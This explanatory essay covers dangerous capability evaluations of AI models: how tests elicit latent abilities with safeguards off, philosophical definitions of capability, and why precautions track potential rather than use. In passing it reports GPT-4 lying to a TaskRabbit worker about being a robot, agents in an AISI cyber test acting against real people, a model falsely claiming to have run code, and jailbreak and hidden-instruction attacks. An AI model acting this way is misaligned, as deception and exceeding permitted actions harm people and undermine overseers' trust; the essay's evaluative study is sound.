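# Dangerous capability evaluations: testing what an AI model could do rather than what it does in use

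## What dangerous capability evaluations are

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could perform, or help a person perform, tasks that lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or making a biological weapon. The companies that train the most advanced models run these tests, usually before release, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, who should have access to it and what safeguards to add. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, put the scale of these harms at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political upheaval comparable to a war between states.

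Most other AI testing looks at how a model behaves in use. For example, a company might measure how often its chatbot gives false, insulting or biased answers to typical customer questions. A dangerous capability evaluation is meant to measure the most a model could do if a determined person drew out its full ability, so testers turn off its protections and give it good tools. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request from the public can therefore still score high.

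### Model and product

A model is a set of weights, the numbers that a company adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or actions. The product a customer gets combines the model with the company's instructions to it, tools such as a web browser, and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, access limits and monitoring that limit how a model's abilities are used.

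Filters, access limits and monitoring are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can switch them off for a test. Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further until it declines certain requests, is harder to undo because it changes the weights themselves. It may not remove the underlying skill, though. Beth Barnes, who ran some of the earliest dangerous capability evaluations, said in the June 2023 interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that models learn to claim they cannot do certain things "whether or not they actually can".

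The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published in March 2023, compares an early version of the language model GPT-4, trained to follow instructions, with the version OpenAI was about to launch. When testers asked for a Twitter profile for a white nationalist, the early version wrote three and the launch version declined. OpenAI often described GPT-4's risks in terms of the early version because it had minimal safeguards.

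A product can also add to a model's abilities. During the same round of testing, a red teamer (an expert a company invites to attack its own system) connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool that checks commercial catalogues. With these, GPT-4 found alternatives to a leukaemia drug that were for sale, although when the red teamer tried to order one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address. The drug was a harmless choice, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Because a model's surroundings can raise or lower its test results, Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without them.

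### A test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could take over a company's network. The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. In this one, a small criminal group with a few thousand dollars and no expert hacker directs a model to break into a mid-sized manufacturer and lock its files for ransom. Security specialists divide the attack into twelve steps. The early ones include mapping the machines on the network and getting one employee's password, and the last is taking control of the account that administers everything. Without a threat model, nobody could explain why these twelve steps matter and other programming tasks don't, which is why *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, makes a threat model part of the definition.

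Next, the evaluators build a simulated version of the manufacturer, with a few dozen simulated computers and made-up employees, e-mail and files. They put it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems, so that a successful attack hurts nobody. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October 2026.

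For a test of hacking skill, the developer supplies a version of the model that refuses less often and switches off the filters that would block hacking requests in the product. If the model refused, the evaluators would not learn how skilled it is. They give the model a command line, the usual security tools and a short statement of the goal. If an early run stalls for a trivial reason, such as the model misreading one tool's output, they fix the tool and start again.

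The evaluators run the test twenty times and count the completed steps in each run. Most runs end after five or six steps, but the best reaches nine. Before the first run, the developer had written down that it would treat the model as possibly able to do what the threat model describes if any single run reached eight steps. The best run has passed that level, so the developer must either add precautions before release or commission harder tests to check whether this is a false alarm.

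AISI ran a test of this kind and published it on 1 December 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier and weaker simulation, "The Last Ones", had a planted route for an attacker to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began on an attacker's machine with a network connection and no passwords. They had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account in the research division. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168; GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards throughout,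 and cautioned that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on.

### Could it, would it, and would harm follow?

In the invented test, the count of nine steps shows the developer that the model could do most of the work of such an attack on that network with that equipment. The developer learns very little about how often the released product would help a criminal or attack a network nobody had told it to attack, because the evaluators chose the goal and weakened the model's refusals beforehand. Researchers call a model's tendency to do such things its propensity, and they test for it separately.

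Whether harm would follow depends largely on things outside the model. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It had no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. Help Net Security also reported that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also saw no evidence in it that a model could evade a capable security team.

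Other caveats suggest that the runs may understate what models could do. AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human help could all improve the results, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The runs showed only that two models could break into a defended simulated network without human help. Forecasting damage would also require facts about defenders and attackers that can't be learned from a simulated network.

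The gap between what a model can do and actual harm is even wider for weapons. In its 2023 tests, OpenAI treated information as only one of several things a would-be weapon maker needs, along with materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licences make hard to get. Experts in those tests found that GPT-4 could shorten some research by several hours compared with ordinary search engines. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it for that purpose.

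### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The practice took its present form around GPT-4. Before launching the model in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose evaluation team, led by Barnes, worried mainly about AI systems that might seize power on their own. ARC wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The team wanted to find out whether this program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up more copies and make itself more robust. They assumed a worst case, and Barnes described the danger threshold as the point at which a model could plausibly replicate itself "assuming no human resistance".

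The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing another language model on a new server. ARC had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the web, so a human browsed on the model's instructions. Sometimes a human also picked the best of several outputs or corrected an invented fact, to see whether the model would succeed once a developer had trained away that kind of mistake. In a well-known exchange, GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

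ARC found the early version of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating itself. Barnes recalled that the model's phishing plans had the right steps in the wrong order, with the fraudulent e-mail going out before the fake website existed. The finding is limited because ARC could not train the model further on its tasks and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the GPT-4 work as an informal pilot that should not be called an audit. The work was covered by non-disclosure agreements, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform OpenAI's decision to release the model. By December 2023, METR was calling the capability it tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term used in *Evaluating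 Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

Barnes acknowledged that when a model failed a task in ARC's tests, it might have lacked the ability or it might have refused, although refusals were not much of an obstacle at the time. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities, had proposed testing ability and propensity separately. Dangerous capability evaluations would measure how far a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations would measure its propensity to do so. The group also offered a rule of thumb for acting on the capability result alone, which was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They listed nine dangerous capabilities,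 including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, political strategy and a model's awareness that it is being tested.

In 2024, as *FUSE* recounts, Mary Phuong and colleagues put the proposal into practice with tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself. Meanwhile, companies wrote such testing into their own safety frameworks. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had listed frameworks from six companies in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In each framework, the company names in advance capabilities that would carry an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. It then tests its models for them and uses the results to help decide what to do next.

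### What evaluators test for, and who they are

Most of the effort today goes into four domains: chemical and biological weapons, which developers usually group with radiological and nuclear ones; cyber attack; automated AI research; and autonomy. Evaluations of automated AI research test whether a model could build or improve other AI systems, including dangerous ones, with little human work. Autonomy evaluations, like ARC's in 2023, test whether a model could obtain money and computing power, and keep copies of itself running, without human help. The list varies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds psychological manipulation and deception. It also cites research in which leading language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and warnings from developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI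 in 2025, that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

Tests within a domain range from cheap to very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model they have already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, they may test it on a specific skill that experts believe attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique. In the most expensive tests, novices attempt a harmless simulation of the attack, some with the model and some without, and developers compare how many in each group succeed.

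Developers test their own models first, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this because staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders. Outside the companies, AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that it was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The arrangement is fragile. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI's partners include an American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Besides doing its own research,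 METR now reviews companies' risk reports about themselves, including Anthropic's 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

Outside evaluators still have the access problems ARC had in 2023. Companies rely on these evaluators more and more, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, which would let evaluators state what access a result was based on. Evaluators at the lowest level can only send the model requests and read the replies, while those at the highest can examine its internal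 workings and have comprehensive information about it.

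## What it means for a model to be able to do something

A model's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in ordinary use. Evaluators who can only send the model requests and read its replies have to infer its capability from what it does. Their conclusion depends on which conditions they count as suitable. Nearly any model can do nearly anything if the prompt may contain the answer. But testing only the company's own chatbot with its filters on can make a dangerous model look harmless.

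Researchers have not agreed on one definition of capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes three candidates. Under the first, a model can add if its answers match the true sums over a stated range of inputs, such as all whole numbers below 1,000. Under the second, a model can add if it contains a circuit, a part of the network that performs addition, even if that circuit is rarely active. The third is adapted from intelligence testing. Researchers give many models many tests, look for the few underlying factors that explain most of the differences in their scores, and call those factors capabilities. The tests in the previous section assess models by their answers and actions, so definitions based on behaviour matter most here.

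### Latent abilities

An early definition came out of OpenAI's work on Codex, a language model that the company had trained further on public computer code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a model as capable of a task if it had "the (possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. A latent capacity is one that the model has but doesn't show in its ordinary replies. They gave two conditions, either of which would be enough to establish it:

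- Someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by training it further on far less data than its original training used, by editing its internals, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
- The model can do some other task that it couldn't solve without doing this one. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers presumably has to add single digits along the way.

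"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced Codex, defines capability in order to identify when a model is doing worse than it could. In one experiment, each programming problem was preceded by three short example programs. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex produced buggy code more often, even when instructed to write correct code. Because it had done better after correct examples, the paper concludes that Codex was capable of better code than it was giving. Another possible explanation was that the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that Codex couldn't write good code after them, but the paper considers this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of bad code. A footnote acknowledges that the definition has "various problems and subtleties" but doesn't explain them.

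Some of these problems came up when Beth Barnes, one of the paper's authors, restated the definition in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A commenter objected that a model's answers alone can never show that it needed to do one task to solve another. The model might do a combined calculation that implies the simpler answer without being able to separate that answer out. The commenter also pointed out that doing arithmetic is different from outputting arithmetic. One reply was that the second condition does need assumptions about what happens inside the model, but that roughly meeting it is enough for safety purposes. On this view, what matters is whether the model could use the knowledge in a plan that outsmarts people, and people also act on subconscious knowledge they can't report. The commenter answered that meeting this looser condition is good evidence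 of an ability but no longer proof, so failed attempts to elicit the ability would have to count as some evidence that the model lacks it.

The first condition also has a gap, because it doesn't define how much further training counts as a little. In another reply under Barnes's post, the commenter admitted to having no precise criterion.

### Three requirements

The Codex definition lists ways to show that a model has an ability, but leaves open what it means to have one. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin take up that question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with the fact that every evaluator has to choose concrete tasks to represent the ability and a rule for what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, the tasks are pairs of numbers and success is the right sum. For more complicated abilities, the choice can go wrong in two ways.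 The test may lack construct validity, meaning that its tasks don't really measure the ability in question, or ecological validity, meaning that they don't resemble the conditions in which the ability would be used. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. We can learn about his skill with Ming vases by testing him on Yuan dynasty vases only if the two are similar enough. Similarly, a simulated company with no security staff may be a valid test of whether a model can break into unmonitored networks, but a poor test of whether it can break into monitored ones.

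With suitable tasks in hand, Harding and Sharadin ask what any sensible account of ability should require, and they arrive at three things.

One requirement for being able to do something is reliability. In their example, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and prints random fragments of text. It could print the correct answer to any question by chance, but nobody would say that it can do chemistry. Likewise, Kevin must get more than one vase right to show that he has the ability.

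An account of capability should separate competence from performance. A person who is distracted or in a dark room may fail a test of a skill without having lost the skill. Language models are extremely sensitive to such conditions. Rewording a prompt can raise a model's score, and a "jailbreak" prompt, written to get around refusal training, can draw out an answer that the model normally refuses to give. It would be odd to say that the jailbreak gave the model knowledge of the answer.

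The third requirement is that success shouldn't be a coincidence. If Kevin has already seen all the vases with their labels on, a perfect score shows only that he remembers the labels. Harding and Sharadin cite the language model BERT, which did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from three rules of thumb, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote new examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

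### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin think most researchers already use what they call the orthodox definition, under which a model is able to do a task if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and any tools. The definition requires reliable success and allows for a competent model to perform badly in the wrong conditions, but it also counts success by coincidence. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever they ask, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. With a prompt like this for every pair of numbers, it would pass a whole addition test.

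Their own definition adds a requirement. A model is able to do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across examples whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. As shorthand, they say the model succeeds when it "tries", though they don't claim that models have intentions.

To find out whether an output is directed at the task, evaluators can check that it changes when they alter something that matters to the task and stays the same when they alter something that doesn't. If a model asked for 23 + 34 is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer from 57 to 58, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should still give 57. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first test because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because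 its answer is likely to change when only the wording does. A model that always forgot to carry the one would pass both tests but get some sums wrong, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

This leads to a procedure for evaluators:

1. Choose what will stand for the ability, and generate many example tasks.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Under each set, run every task and record the output.
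4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard the outputs that were not directed at the task.
5. If under some set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on the tasks that remain, conclude that it has the ability. If no set works, conclude that it does not.

Suppose a model receives 200 additions under one prompt. It refuses or changes the subject 40 times, attempts the other 160 and gets 152 right. Its raw score is 76%, but the relevant measure of its ability is its 95% success rate when it attempts the task. For dangerous tasks the difference can be much larger, because refusal training may stop the model from attempting most of them. Evaluators need to fix the test for what counts as a real attempt in advance, because otherwise they could push the score as high as they liked by excluding failures afterwards. Harding and Sharadin add that the fewer outputs remain after the fourth step, the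 less anyone should conclude from them.

The perturbation test has limits that its inventors acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so evaluators have little they can vary. A behavioural test also cannot distinguish between two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In such cases, evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

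I'm less convinced by the last step, at least as a rule for declaring a model safe.

 

Evaluators can prove that a model has an ability by finding one prompt that works, but they can't rule the ability out after a hundred failed prompts, because the next one might work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* makes the same point about further training, which often reveals unexpected abilities but can't rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

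### Abilities that a filter masks

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a perfect content filter that blocks the model whenever it is about to produce a harmful answer. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its generic ability to produce such answers but lacks the deployment-specific ability to do so within that product. The filter masks the ability, much as thick bubble wrap keeps a vase from breaking without making it less fragile. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses Ben, who is still an excellent swimmer but can't save a drowning child because someone has tied him to a chair.

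To test what a model can do in a particular deployment, evaluators hold fixed whatever the user can't change and vary the rest, which for a public chatbot is mostly the prompt. A model may also be able to do a task in one deployment without having the general skill. For example, if an auctioneer only ever shows Kevin vases he has memorised, Kevin can do his job without being able to spot forgeries in general. Memorised answers make a test of general skill unreliable, but a model that had only memorised a working attack on a common program could still be dangerous, because it could help someone attack that program.

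Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter because it changes the model itself. Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly leaves the ability intact and reduces how often the model tries. They point out that it alters the model little compared with earlier training, that a little further training undoes it, and that jailbreaks bypass it.

Even if refusal training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The conditional definition would then credit it with an ability that most people would say the training had removed. Kittle retells a 1968 example of this problem from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which Larry has such a pathological aversion to red sweets that he can't even try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, yet it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Harding and Sharadin have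 a fallback definition, which requires some action that is practically available to the model and that would lead to success if the model tried it. Kittle argues that the original version of this fallback, which other philosophers devised for human abilities, doesn't escape Lehrer's objection.

Evaluators can live with this dispute, since a test in which the model refuses every task tells them nothing about its ability anyway.

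### Revealing an ability or adding one

Harding and Sharadin say that fine-tuning, or further training, strictly speaking produces a new model, so what the new model can do is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is strong when the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

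Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure in bits the difference between a model with a latent ability and a model with none. Both can get the same score before training, and both can improve with it, so they look at how the improvement happens. As the model works through the training examples for the first time, they add up its prediction error on each correct answer just before it learns from that answer. They then subtract the total error the trained model would make on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training examples. If the answers are random, the remainder is about zero on average, however long the training lasts, because there is nothing general to learn.

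Donoway and colleagues use two simplified cases to show why revealing an ability a model already has should look different from teaching it a new one. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, and a single example may be enough to show which is wanted. Teaching is slower when a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 100 pieces and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. Another case shows that early progress may come from learning the answer's format, such as starting with "The answer is", before the model has gained any skill. They present each case to illustrate a single effect, but real training mixes these effects.

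A parallel result in research on hidden behaviours suggests that light training reveals more about the original model than heavy training does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three bad behaviours: claiming to have run code it hadn't run, lashing out at users, and recommending hard drugs. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made the model do the first, but none that made it do the other two. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the adjustable values in a small add-on to the model, the false claims reached 64% of the level that training the whole add-on produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. Training too large a share of the values removed this difference. The model was presumably capable of all three behaviours from the start, so the experiment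 distinguishes tendencies rather than abilities.

None of this draws a sharp boundary between bringing out a latent ability and teaching a new one, but a safety decision may not need one. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one requires more information. A developer needs to know whether the people in its threat model have the resources to do the training.

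### Where the model ends and its tools begin

GPT-4 needed outside tools to find purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug, so whether the model itself had that ability depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function that scores possible next pieces of text. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the procedure that turns those scores into words. They admit that this is largely a convention, and their rule for choosing one is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. If developers chain several model calls together in an elaborate way, it makes more sense to treat the result as a new model.

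*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. It identifies a system by features such as its name, version and architecture, and records its tools, settings and computing budget separately as its "operational context". Readers can then see which tools a result depended on and ask whether an attacker would have them. This record doesn't show how much the tools contributed to the result. Running a weaker model with the same tools would help to show that. If the weaker model scores just as well, the tools probably account for most of the success.

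### When rare success is enough

Harding and Sharadin's first requirement is reliability, but they allow that the required level depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 35 attempts, it is already slightly above 50%.

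Making many attempts helps a user who can recognise a success. In the Codex experiments, a version of the model with extra training solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem and automatic tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the benefit came from being able to test the programs. An intruder guessing a password knows at once when a guess works, but a novice with 100 laboratory protocols, two of them correct, may have no way to tell which two. Recognising a success matters less when the user can use every attempt and needs only one to work, as when a fraudster sends 100 different e-mails to 100 employees.

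The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success, but a 2% average can come from tasks with very different chances. The main Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. If every problem had carried that same chance, the model would have solved practically all of them with 100 independent attempts at each, but it solved 70.2%. Its chance of success varied widely between problems, and was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three that Chen and colleagues printed. Repeated attempts would not help a model that averages 2% because it always solves one task in fifty and never solves the others.

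Small tests can miss rare successes. If the true success rate is 2%, twenty runs will produce no successes about two times in three. An evaluator who then used the observed rate of zero to calculate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would also get zero. Chen and colleagues warned that calculating from the observed rate in this way gives biased estimates. They generated 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of up to 100 attempts would include at least one correct one.

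The number of attempts needs a limit, or even UNIFORM would count as able to write anything. This limit can come from the threat model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so a criminal group with $5,000 could pay for 29 runs at that price. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the group would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

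## Why precautions are tied to potential rather than to behaviour in use

In April 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the company had concluded that the model was too good at hacking for a broad release to be responsible. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before less careful groups had similar models. Because the public had never used the model, Anthropic had no record of public misuse and based its decision on what the model could do.

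The case for acting this way rests on four claims:

1. Safeguards can fail, and other people can obtain a model's weights by theft or because the developer publishes them.
2. People find better tools and methods after a model's release, so early use understates later use.
3. Severe harms are rare and hard to undo, so evidence from use comes too late.
4. Developers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can measure risk.

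### Safeguards fail and weights get out

Safeguards protect the public only while they work and the developer controls the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this protection can fail. Users can write jailbreak prompts, and attackers can hide instructions in text that a model will read, such as an e-mail telling an AI assistant to send them its owner's data. Anyone else who gets the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

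Running a trained model costs far less than creating one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models at the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create, which means many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build one. Someone can also steal a model before its release, when there is no behaviour in use to examine.

One objection is that a company running a model on its own computers has defences that don't depend on the model refusing. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) pointed out that the company can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal far more about intent than any single request. It can then suspend the account, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter others. They also noted that developers had published little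 evidence of how well such monitoring works.

If monitoring works, it is a good reason to release a capable model under supervision. But the developer has to know what the model could do without monitoring to decide how good the monitoring must be. A test with the safeguards on measures the model's ability and the safeguards together, and its result no longer applies once someone copies the weights and runs the model without them. This matters most for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, since it can't monitor them afterwards or take them back.

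### People get more out of a model after its release

People can get better results from a model even when its weights stay the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways this can happen. Users can use more computation for each answer. They can build better systems around the model, with tools, carefully written prompts or several copies of the model working together. They can also give it things its developer never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens.

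The gains can be large. Researchers got a small, freely available model, Qwen3-4B, to perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini through a new method that uses extra computation on each answer. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and used it for espionage. Some gains need no engineering. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of users who discovered that a language model solved problems much better when asked to reason step by step.

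Critics could reply that the model still limits what any surrounding system can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. One of them was Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw. But they argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a given level of ability, even if the highest level doesn't change.

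An objection that is harder to answer is that improvements after release also make test results go out of date. Evaluators can use only the tools and methods that exist when they run the test, and Goemans and colleagues themselves argue that testing before release "may become structurally inefficient". Unlike anyone watching ordinary use, evaluators can deliberately give the model the best tools known at the time, but they have to test again when better ones appear. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to assessing and reducing risks continuously, before and after a model goes on the market.

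### A clean record proves little about rare disasters

A company whose model has caused no disaster in a million uses might take this as evidence that the model is safe. The record does count for something, and a short calculation shows how much. Let p be the chance that a single use leads to a severe event. If every use has the same chance and the uses are independent of each other, the chance of a million uses without an event is (1 − p)^1,000,000. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

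(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 in a million.

If the true rate were above 3 in a million, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against higher rates, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. At such a rate, a billion further uses would cause about 3,000 severe events. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero.

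Other industries demand far lower rates for their worst accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. To demonstrate this from a clean record alone, an airline would need about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, which nobody could collect before an aircraft's first passenger flight.

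The calculation also assumes that future users resemble past ones and that somebody notices every severe event. The record is probably weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to hurt anyone. If one use in 100,000 comes from a competent person attempting serious harm, a million uses include only ten such attempts. If all ten fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the same level of confidence. Koessler and colleagues also note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so some harm may already be under way.

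On its own, though, the calculation would justify restricting almost anything. A million uneventful uses of a spell-checker give the same upper bound of 3 in a million, but nobody worries about spell-checkers, because there is no plausible way for one to kill thousands of people. A capability test helps to find out whether there is such a way for an AI model. If the test shows that the model could do most of the work of a serious attack, a record of harmless use is weak reassurance.

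Waiting for evidence makes sense when mistakes are small and the developer can correct them, but less sense when a single mistake could kill thousands of people or when the developer has published the weights and can't withdraw them.

However, waiting also has a benefit, because users discover things about a model that its developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this and quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of its abilities. More recently, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours emerged only while Anthropic's own staff were using it under monitoring, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal use. The Institute concluded that testing before release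 remains necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control. It preferred staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

The Mythos example is more about what the model tended to do than what it could do, but the objection also applies to ability. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which should be more common than disasters and so provide evidence sooner. The claim that evidence from use comes too late is therefore strongest for unrestricted release. A developer that first gives a model to a few hundred monitored users may learn of a danger in time, if warning signs appear before the severe event and the developer can still withdraw the model.

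### Ability is easier to measure than risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Estimating the risk from a model requires knowing how many people would try to misuse it, how skilled they are and how good society's defences are. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents to learn from, and that no single organisation has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in national infrastructure. A developer can run a capability test with far less of this information.

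They recommend that a company still start by deciding how much risk it would accept, for example by limiting how far its model may raise the chance of a certain kind of attack. It should then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and base its release decisions mainly on whether the model has them. The next section covers how companies write such thresholds and turn them into test scores.

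One objection is that companies may measure what is convenient instead of what matters. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and they found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make the limits too strict, because the people who would misuse the ability may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. It can also make the limits inconsistent, since a company could hold back a model for hacking skills that add little risk while releasing one whose biological skills add much more.

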